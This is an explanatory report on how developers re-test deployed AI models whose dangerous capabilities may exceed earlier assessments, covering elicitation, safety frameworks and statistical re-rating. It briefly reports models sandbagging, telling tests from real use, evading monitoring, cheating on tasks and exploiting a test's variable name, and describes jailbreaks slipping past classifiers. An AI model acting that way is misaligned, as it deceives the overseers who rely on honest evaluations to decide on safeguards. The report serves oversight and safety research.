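# Re-testing deployed AI models and responding when they prove more capable than assessed

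## How a capability assessment can go out of date

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous abilities before release and base the release decision largely on the results. People then use the model for months or years, and in that time its developer or someone outside may find that it can do more than the tests showed. Carmakers and drug companies have recall systems for products that turn out to be more dangerous than early tests suggested. Whether an AI model can be recalled depends largely on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up the model.

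### What the tests measure

A capability assessment is a finding by a developer or an outside evaluator about which dangerous tasks a model can and cannot do. Assessments usually cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The quickest method compares a new model with an older one that its developer already considers safe. For example, if the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer infers that it adds no biological risk. Other assessments test for a single skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon. In the most direct assessments, novices work through a simulation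 of an attack's main steps, with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards or security.

Evaluators can't safely test whether a model would help someone attack a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to do this for hacking. They start from a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Ideally, evaluators set the passing score by watching how non-experts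 and apprentice security workers do on the same exercises with only internet search to help. If the model can't lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level, the evaluators conclude that it gives this attacker no dangerous help. Every step involves judgment, and Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model happens to do badly.

### The inability argument

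A developer can use results like these to argue that a model is safe to release because it is unable to cause the harm in question. This is called an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024), a catalogue of ways to justify the safety of an AI system, illustrates it with a robber and a diamond. An infant won't steal the diamond even if it is unguarded. A robber in jail won't steal it either, but only while the jail holds him. A developer who makes an inability argument is claiming that the model is like the infant, harmless even without restrictions.

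That conclusion depends on several premises. The red team, the people who play the attacker during testing, must be about as good as real attackers at thinking up ways to cause harm. The proxy tasks must be ones a model has to master before it could carry out those plans. The model must fail them even after fine-tuning (further training, here on worked examples of the tasks), and the fine-tuning must bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must also keep failing them for as long as it is in use, whatever people learn to do with it.

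*Safety Cases* points out that a few successes show a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators tested it badly. An assessment therefore depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing at the time of use. How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues accept a modest effort where the worry is an amateur. For the most capable attackers, they want repeated rounds of better prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work yields little, and even then a state may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on that no evaluator can match. Company policies don't always match elicitation to the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy half marks on this because it listed elicitation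 methods but didn't tie them to the effort a real attacker would make.

### Why the result has a date

Elicitation keeps improving after a model's release. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques then available: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (a program around the model that organises its work on longer tasks), selection among several candidate answers, and generation of new training data. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. For most, it was more than a fivefold increase, and for some, more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, so many people besides the developer can afford to improve a model. These estimates come from existing literature, not new experiments,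 and they vary by task.

Letting a model work for longer can have a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, tested recent models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

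Their hacking results bear most directly on inability arguments. Ten models dating from April 2025 to April 2026 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving when the tokens ran out. "Still improving" has a definite meaning here. McFadyen and colleagues computed

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y(B) is the success rate, in percentage points, at the full budget B. They treated a curve as nearly flat only if g fell below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that gained 2 points over the last doubling would have a g of about 6.6. So even 50 million tokens did not reveal a ceiling for any of the ten models. The models did learn after each submission whether it was right, which can help a lot: on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gain from a larger budget was 15 points with such feedback and 8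 without. But a hacker who gets into a system generally knows it. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each generation by more than the last.

An assessment therefore means little without a record of when and how the evaluators made it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) even argue that a capability claim without its elicitation details is really a claim about a test configuration. They found such records scarce in the applied academic literature they audited. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the evaluation date. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on.

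According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after release. Testing with more tokens may not solve this problem. In the extreme case, called sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

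Developers can allow for some of this with a capability margin, a gap between a model's measured ability and the threshold. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, that includes such a margin. It leaves room for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and requires a new safety case once actual gains use up that room. Because the margin is based on a forecast, an unexpectedly good piece of scaffolding could use it up in a week.

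### Three discoveries that look alike

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on breaking into a mock-up of a water company's network. The model works through an agent program that lets it type commands and read the output. The program discards the early part of the record once it gets long, and the model fails all 20 attempts. The developer concludes that the model can't do the task and releases it with only light safeguards against hacking. Five months later a hobbyist publishes an agent program that keeps running notes and retries failed steps. With it, the same model breaks in on 9 of 20 attempts.

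A capability assessment can go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. If someone writes a program that lets a deployed model do a task it failed in testing, the model could have done that task on the day of release had the program existed then. The original assessment reported the test result accurately but was wrong about what the model could do.

An assessment goes out of date when the developer changes its product, for example by updating the weights or connecting the model to a web browser or a tool for running code. The assessment may have been right about the earlier version. The line between an outdated assessment and a mistaken one isn't always sharp. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) separates risks that testers missed from risks that arise when people improve a deployed model. Under that division, a hobbyist's program that extends the model would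 count as an improvement. For choosing a response, it seems more useful to ask whether the developer's own product has changed, because a developer can undo its own changes but can't withdraw a program that someone else has published.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop users from reaching an ability the model has. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and can block them. Suppose the developer had known from the start that its model could break into the network and had relied on a classifier to block such requests. If a user then found a wording that the classifier missed, this would reveal a weakness in the classifier, but the capability assessment would still be correct.

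A recording of a deployed model doing something dangerous could mean that its safeguards failed, that the developer underestimated it, or that the model or its tools have changed since the assessment. Testing the model without its safeguards helps to distinguish these causes. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely published results for both the unprotected and the protected version, and recommended that they do so. If the unprotected version could already do the dangerous task in the original test, only the safeguards have failed. If it couldn't, but the same version with the same tools now can under better elicitation, the developer underestimated it.

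### What is left when the inability argument fails

In the invented case, the developer thought the model safe with light safeguards because it couldn't break in, and that reason no longer holds. Bowen and colleagues judge that a model with no dangerous capabilities may be safe to deploy even if it often complies with dangerous requests. If a model that complies also has dangerous capabilities, they want stronger protection before any deployment. The hobbyist's program has given the model a dangerous capability, but its safeguards are the same as before.

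The developer then needs a control argument, which is that the model could do harm but the restrictions around it prevent this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers sample wording with three claims: restrictions keep the system from using its dangerous capabilities, nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and nobody will steal its weights. A sound inability argument needs none of these, but the developer now has to keep all three true as long as the model is in service. The paper also lists refusal training beside inability as a limit internal to the model. That seems a mistake for this purpose, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and fine-tuning can remove the refusal.

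*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers who keep their weights private often combine training, content classifiers and enforcement of their usage policies. For biology and chemistry, some developers already no longer rely on their models being unable to help with weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. A later finding of greater biological ability would be less of a shock to those developers, although safeguards designed to stop novices might not be enough for a model that can help experts.

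### From assessment to response

What a developer can do about such a finding depends on how it released the model. In closed deployment, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers usually reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The type of release also affects testing. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), evaluators can assess a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but must assess open weights by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of them through fine-tuning.

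The strongest responses are rollback, withdrawal and recall, and their names are easy to confuse. Rollback replaces the current version of a deployed model with an earlier one. It can undo a harmful update, but it does not remove an ability that the earlier version shares. Withdrawal ends further supply of a model or product. Recall also deals with the copies that customers already have, by return, disabling or repair. The EU AI Act makes much the same distinction for AI systems. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, say that withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being offered on the market, while recall aims to return, disable or take out of service a system that organisations already have. For a closed model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because customers hold no copy and switching off access ends both supply and use.

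Developers assess a model, release it, watch it, re-assess it and respond to what they find, in a repeating cycle. Watching includes following what outsiders achieve with similar models, and Goemans and colleagues suggest public leaderboards for AI agents as one source. A re-evaluation trigger is a date, an event or a finding that means someone must test the model again. Companies set their own schedules for re-testing. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals and also after triggers such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement in what people can get from the model. After re-testing, the developer has to decide whether the new evidence outweighs the old. If the developer responds by changing the model, the cycle starts again.

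O'Brien and colleagues, writing only about models whose developers control access, borrow a similar loop from cybersecurity that starts with preparation. Before anything goes wrong, the developer should settle who can decide to restrict the model, what evidence would justify it, and what customers will use instead. Goemans and colleagues warn that even a well-prepared developer could fail, because harm may spread faster than anyone monitoring the model can notice and respond, and because developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or take it off the market.

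## When developers commit to test deployed models again

Developers make most of their promises to re-test deployed models in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set capability thresholds and describe what the developer will do when a model reaches one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed testing after deployment as a common element. But each company chooses what triggers a re-evaluation and can change those triggers.

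### Five kinds of trigger

What triggers a re-test matters a lot in the hypothetical water company case, where a hobbyist's agent program brought out a dangerous ability in the model five months after release.

A calendar trigger requires the developer to test at fixed intervals, whatever has happened in between. With a three-month interval, the developer would test at month three, too early for the hobbyist's program, and again at month six. On average, a discovery made at a random time comes half an interval before the next test. Rerunning the old test will probably give the old result, so the evaluators also need the hobbyist's program or something as good.

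A compute trigger takes effect when the computing used to train a model has grown by a set factor. Companies usually state the factor in effective compute, which multiplies growth in raw computing by growth in the efficiency of training methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), three times the computing, used three times as efficiently, is a ninefold increase. The trigger suits a model that is still in training, but it would not be set off by the hobbyist's program, because nobody has trained the model further.

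Some policies instead base re-testing on accumulated elicitation gains, which addresses the problem more directly. But progress in prompting and tools has no standard unit, so a company that adopts this trigger ends up counting months, much as it would under a fixed schedule.

Other policies require a new test when the developer changes the model or its tools. That covers the developer's own updates but not what outsiders build.

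An outside report or an incident could reveal the hobbyist's program soonest, if somebody tells the developer. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic lists a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, a bug bounty programme that includes the company's classifiers, and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. These channels seem better suited to reporting weaknesses in safeguards than gains in ability. A hobbyist who has made an old model better at hacking practice systems may not think of that as a safety issue. A company can also accept such reports without promising to repeat its capability assessment in response.

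### Anthropic's intervals, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has kept a public log of changes since, so its promises are unusually easy to follow. The first version called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also set a capability margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, wider than the fourfold gap between tests, so a model that passed one test should not have reached the threshold before the next.

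The company missed the three-month deadline within a year. In its review of that first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing its latest evaluations three days late and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. More importantly for the quality of the results, it also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area of risk, the evaluators had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

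Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, doubled the testing interval from three months to six. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic explained that the three-month rule had led its teams to test often when they should have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise figure. Instead of requiring evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation, Anthropic asked them to match the effort they expected from real adversaries.

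That last change is an improvement if evaluators follow it. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company tried as hard as an adversary would, though they can check whether it tested within three months.

Two revisions in 2025, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), kept the six-month rule. One of them added a promise to reconsider the list of capability thresholds whenever the company moved to a stronger set of safeguards. That promise does not oblige anyone to test a model.

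By early 2026, test results had become less conclusive. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A strict testing schedule is less useful when the tests can't settle the question, which may partly explain what came next.

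### What a Risk Report has to cover

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole framework. It dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers and introduced Risk Reports, public documents that assess the dangers and safeguards of the company's models together. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026. It requires a Risk Report to cover every model that is publicly deployed on the report's coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. For each model, Anthropic must set out its capability evaluations and their results, describe the safeguards and how well they work,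 estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it gives a reason. It must also disclose noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from those it described in the previous report.

Anthropic's policy expressly covers old models, which many frameworks do not, but it sets no date for evaluating them. It requires Anthropic to reassess the risk and put "significant effort" into investigating the case for it, with capability evaluations as one example of how. For a model released a year ago, Anthropic could apparently meet this requirement without new tests, by citing those from the release and arguing that they still hold.

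Anthropic's first two reports give some idea of how it interprets its commitment. The February *Risk Report* (2026) concentrated on Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and covered others more briefly. For chemical and biological weapons, it also examined Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model under a lighter set of protections. This approach is sensible, because if the strongest model under a given level of protection is safe enough, weaker models with the same protection should be too. But it assumes that the same model is strongest in each dangerous field, and remains so after outsiders have improved the weaker ones.

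The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed on 14 August and gives even less space to the company's other models. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger of models acting on aims their developers did not intend, begins on page 17. The part on models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 begins on page 75, and the next part begins on page 76.

Still, reviewing models already deployed did uncover a problem. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the August document disclosed an 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers and downgraded one of the company's February verdicts. The problem was a missing safeguard, so it provides little evidence about whether the reports would catch an underestimated capability. But a company that had promised to review only new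 models might have had no reason to publish the correction.

### What forces an early update

Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases publicly that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, well beyond those of any model analysed so far.

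Neither event is a discovery about a model that is already public. If a hobbyist's program made a year-old Claude model much better at a dangerous task, the policy would not require an early update. If the program appeared the day after a Risk Report's coverage date, Anthropic could publish that report 30 days later without mentioning the program, and would then have up to six months to publish the next one. Nearly seven months could pass before the policy required the company to take the program into account. The company can act sooner, and a Risk Report may include information more recent than its coverage date.

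Anthropic has loosened the timing slightly since April. Under version 3.1, a report covered all models public on the day of publication. The company introduced the coverage date in July, saying it wanted thorough reports without having to include very recent changes at short notice. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that this was before the release of Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but was now a long time.

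Anthropic also narrowed the conditions under which a new public model requires a separate analysis. In April, a new model was compared with those in the latest Risk Report. Now it is compared with any model whose risks the company has analysed publicly, including in a system card, the document it publishes with each release. If two much stronger models come out in a row, the second may no longer require a separate analysis. This may make little difference in practice, because the second model will have its own system card.

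### Whether Anthropic weakened its promise

Anthropic has loosened its testing commitment twice. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, and in 2026 it dropped the fixed requirement for a comprehensive assessment. The reports that replaced those assessments offer more in other respects, because they are public, cover safeguards as well as abilities, and come at least as often. A reader of the February report could learn what protections an older model had and why Anthropic thought them sufficient.

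Outside commentators disagreed about the rewrite as a whole. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the greater transparency but pointed out that the reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For re-testing, the missed deadline and rushed elicitation of 2024 give GovAI's point about honesty some force. The point would be stronger if Anthropic had retained a minimum commitment that outsiders could check, such as re-testing each model still on sale every year.

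Outside review partly makes up for this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the coverage date, which is slow for a warning about a model that people use every day.

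### Other companies' wording

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first gave specific figures for when to test and later dropped them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, listed a doubling of effective compute as a trigger for testing. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies left these figures out of the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

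OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies to new deployments and to significant changes in existing ones, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. For unchanged models, OpenAI commits only to following developments in elicitation and reassessing its evaluations as needed, and the framework sets no date for re-testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a "lower bound" on what a model can do. If so, that is a reason to re-test every model in service, since the lower bound can only rise as methods improve.

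The wording may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in view, expressly applies the company's process for assessing and reducing risk to covered models that it "has deployed externally". Applying this process to a deployed model does not in itself commit OpenAI to testing it again by a certain date.

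Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This obligation lasts until the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Amazon's February 2025 framework calls for re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully increase their abilities. Neither clause clearly covers an unchanged model that outsiders have learned to get more from.

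Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, has the clearest rule of these policies for re-testing an unchanged model. It provides for a preliminary assessment of the models in its scope at least every six months, to track gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model that shows signs of advanced ability then gets a deeper assessment.

| Policy | What leads to a new assessment | Unchanged deployed models |
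|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | Covered by the six-month rule |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | Covered, but no date for new tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New or significantly changed deployments; better elicitation | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A later version with meaningful gains | Not clearly covered |
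| Amazon, February 2025 | A major update | Not clearly covered |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | At least every six months | Covered |

### Who can set the duty aside

A company rarely needs a formal waiver, because its own staff decide whether the trigger applies. Both of Anthropic's early-update rules depend on what the company determines about a model's abilities or risks. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgment calls on how to interpret it. That officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report and have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the normal shareholder structure, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's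 leadership decides.

Anthropic has added some checks on this discretion. The trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report. Roughly once a year, a third party also examines whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. This examination should reveal a late report.

A company can also change the policy. Anthropic's board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and the company put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the July version revised the threshold for automated research one week before the coverage date of the August report. Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It gave its reasons openly and described the threshold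 as hard to define precisely. Still, the result of a new assessment can change because the threshold did. A report that gave the result under both the old and the new wording would let readers see whether the revision had changed it.

### Models that keep learning

Rules about new versions are written for models that stay fixed between releases, but some AI systems may keep changing. A developer could continually update a model's weights from its work with users, or leave the weights alone and let the model accumulate notes that it consults on later tasks.

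Suppose a developer updates a model every night, and each update raises its success rate on a dangerous task by 0.2 percentage points. A rule that requires testing only when a version is meaningfully better than the previous one would never require a test, even though the success rate would rise from 5% to 45% over 200 nights.

Measuring from the last full assessment would solve part of this problem, but a compute trigger would probably still fail. Learning in use might need as little computing as the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, which is far less than a fourfold increase. The developer would have to measure ability directly. It could save a copy of the model every month, run a short set of dangerous-capability tests on it, and order a full assessment once the score had changed by a set amount since the last full assessment.

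Stored notes are harder to deal with, because there may be no new version. Two customers can start with identical models and have quite different ones after a year. One model may have spent that year on network security and kept a record of every method that worked, which a test of the developer's clean copy would miss. The developer would need to test a sample of models with their accumulated notes, which may contain customers' confidential work, or limit what the notes can hold. A calendar trigger at least sets a date for such tests, because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that a new version exists.

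### The case for testing less often

Frequent testing takes skilled people away from other safety work. A company that tests ten deployed models every quarter in four areas of risk would run 160 assessments a year. Anthropic complained that its three-month rule crowded out better tests.

A simple calculation shows when that complaint is justified. Suppose a new way of using a model appears at a random time, the developer tests every T months, and each test has a probability p of revealing the added ability. If the tests are independent, the average delay before discovery is

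delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A rushed test every three months that finds the ability 40% of the time gives an average delay of 6 months, while a careful test every six months that finds it 80% of the time gives 4.5 months. But if the rushed test finds the ability more than two-thirds of the time, even a perfect test every six months has a longer average delay. Doubling the interval therefore shortens the delay only when the rushed tests are fairly poor and the extra time improves them. These figures assume that each test is independent. In practice, evaluators who repeat the same weak method will tend to miss the same thing each time, which strengthens Anthropic's argument for longer intervals.

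A company could still keep the fixed schedule. OpenAI's framework combines automated evaluations, which take few resources, with less frequent "Deep Dives", and a company could run the automated ones on every live model each month. These would only need to show whether a model had improved enough to justify a closer look, not whether it was dangerous. The company could reserve Deep Dives for the strongest model under each level of safeguards, much as Anthropic did in February, and for any older model whose score had jumped. It could also retire models that few people use, so that there were fewer to test.

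If evaluators run cheap tests each month with the same old agent program, the scores will stay flat however much outsiders learn to do with the model. Someone has to keep adding the best public tools and prompting methods to the tests, which takes about the same effort whether the company has two live models or twenty.

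## Deciding whether new evidence overturns an assessment

If a re-test or an outside report suggests that a model can do more than its developer thought, the developer has to decide whether to change the model's rating, which is the level of dangerous capability the developer formally assigned to it. Much of the work in making this decision is making the new result comparable with the old one.

### From a finding to a new rating

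Some surprising scores come from a fault in the test, so the developer should start by reproducing the result on the deployed version with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test that asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

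Outsiders often can't do this checking. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators who have only the commercial version face guardrails that hide what the model can do and usage limits that allow too few attempts for a reliable result. They also note that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after an update has replaced it.

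Next, the developer runs the old test with the new method and changes nothing else. If it also switched to new tasks, a higher score might only mean that the new tasks were easier. Rerunning the old method helps too, because changes to a test's scoring and infrastructure can affect results. OpenAI reported in September that such changes to one hacking benchmark had slightly raised scores since July.

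The developer then compares the results with the capability threshold and the capability margin. Developers usually have several test results, so they need a rule for combining them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to its GPT-5.6 models, describes a majority rule for biology. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed three of the four tests for the "High" level and kept that rating. OpenAI had three tests for "Critical", the level above, but skipped the third after the model fell short on the first two, because the result could no longer change the majority.

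A majority rule guards against one faulty test, but it can override a genuine demonstration. If a model has done the dangerous task and the developer has reproduced the result, two failures on proxy tasks shouldn't outweigh it.

The decision needs at least three possible outcomes: the model is still safely below the threshold, it has reached the threshold, or the developer can no longer show that it is safely below. In the third case, the inability argument no longer holds, and the developer has to act as if the model might be dangerous, even without proof that it is.

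Finally, the developer records the model version, the date, the method, the scores under the old and new methods, and who decided what and why. OpenAI could keep this record in its system cards, which it already adds to after release. On 3 August, for example, it added new security results to the card for GPT-5.6.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 80 hacking tasks and sets the capability threshold at a 50% success rate. The developer also sets an action line at 35%, leaving a margin of 15 percentage points for later improvements in elicitation. In the first test, the model solves 16 tasks, or 20%.

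With only 80 tasks, that figure depends partly on luck. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96. For 16 successes in 80 tasks, the interval runs from 12.7% to 30.0%. Even the upper end is below the action line, so it still holds that the model is safely below the threshold, as the developer claimed.

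Five months later, someone publishes a better agent program. The developer uses it to run the same model on the same tasks, and the model solves 31 of 80, or 38.8%, with an interval from 28.8% to 49.7%. The whole interval is still below 50%, so the developer can't say the model has reached the threshold. But the score is above the action line, so the claim lapses.

The improvement probably wasn't luck, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. If the new program made no difference, a gap this large between two separate sets of 80 tasks would occur only about once in 100 comparisons. Because the tasks were the same both times, the developer can run a more sensitive test by counting the tasks whose outcome changed. If the new program solved 17 tasks that the old one failed and failed 2 that the old one solved, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

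The developer should also decide beforehand whether to compare the measured success rate or the upper end of its interval with the action line. On an 80-task test, the model can solve up to 27 tasks and stay below the line if the developer uses the measured rate, but only 19 if it uses the upper end. Using the upper end also gives the developer a reason to run larger tests, because a success rate of 25% fails on 80 tasks, where the upper end is 35.5%, but passes on 320 tasks, where it is 30.0%.

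Real intervals can be far wider. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, its best estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is too wide to settle a rating in either direction, and METR didn't consider the measurement robust. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

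Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance variation in the particular tasks and attempts. In the invented case, the upper end of the first interval was 30.0%, but the same weights later scored 38.8% with a better program. OpenAI's August document describes testing at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an "upper bound" on capability, but later repeats the company's view that evaluations give only a "lower bound". It is safer to treat results as a lower bound when planning.

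### How long a result lasts

A developer can estimate how soon a result will go out of date. Let T be the threshold, U the upper end of the interval, and r the number of percentage points that better elicitation adds each month. If the weights don't change, then after t months the success rate should be no higher than U + rt. It stays below the threshold as long as that sum is less than T, which gives

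longest safe gap = (T − U) / r

After the first test, the model is 50 − 30 = 20 points below the threshold. The developer could wait 8 months before testing again if the model gains 2.5 points a month, or 4 months if it gains 5. The action line is only 5 points away, so re-testing before the model could cross it means waiting no more than 2 months at the slower rate or 1 month at the faster. After the second test, the model is only 0.3 points below the threshold, a gap it could close in less than four days at the slower rate.

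These figures don't include the time needed to run the next test and respond to its results, so the developer should subtract that time as well. If testing and adding new safeguards take six weeks, the 8 months become about 6.5.

The formula's weakest assumption is that gains are steady. The agent program in the example added almost 19 points at once, which is seven and a half months of progress at the slower rate. The rate has to come from past experience, often with other models, and it may not stay constant even on average. Success rates often rise slowly at first and faster in the middle of the scale, so a model at 20% could improve faster as it approaches 50%.

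The calculation also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, the model it released in September, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring in adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. This isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. But if a model did hide its ability, U would be too low and the formula would make the model seem safer than it is.

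The formula is more useful for rejecting a schedule than for approving one. A company that tests every six months and expects gains of 5 points a month can tell its schedule is too slow, even if everything goes smoothly. It would learn much less if its schedule passed, because one good agent program could still produce a larger gain than expected.

### Safety cases that change after release

The same problem affects whole safety cases, which can depend on dozens of claims like "the model solves fewer than 35% of these tasks". One of these claims may become false without anyone realizing how this affects the rest of the argument. Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update safety cases after deployment as an open research question.

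Aviation engineers have worked on a version of this called dynamic assurance. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) link measurements of a system's performance to the parts of the safety case they bear on. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously, for which they derive safety indicators and revise the risk assessment as measurements come in. They also outline a formal notion of consistency between the indicators and the safety case, so that software can help maintain the link.

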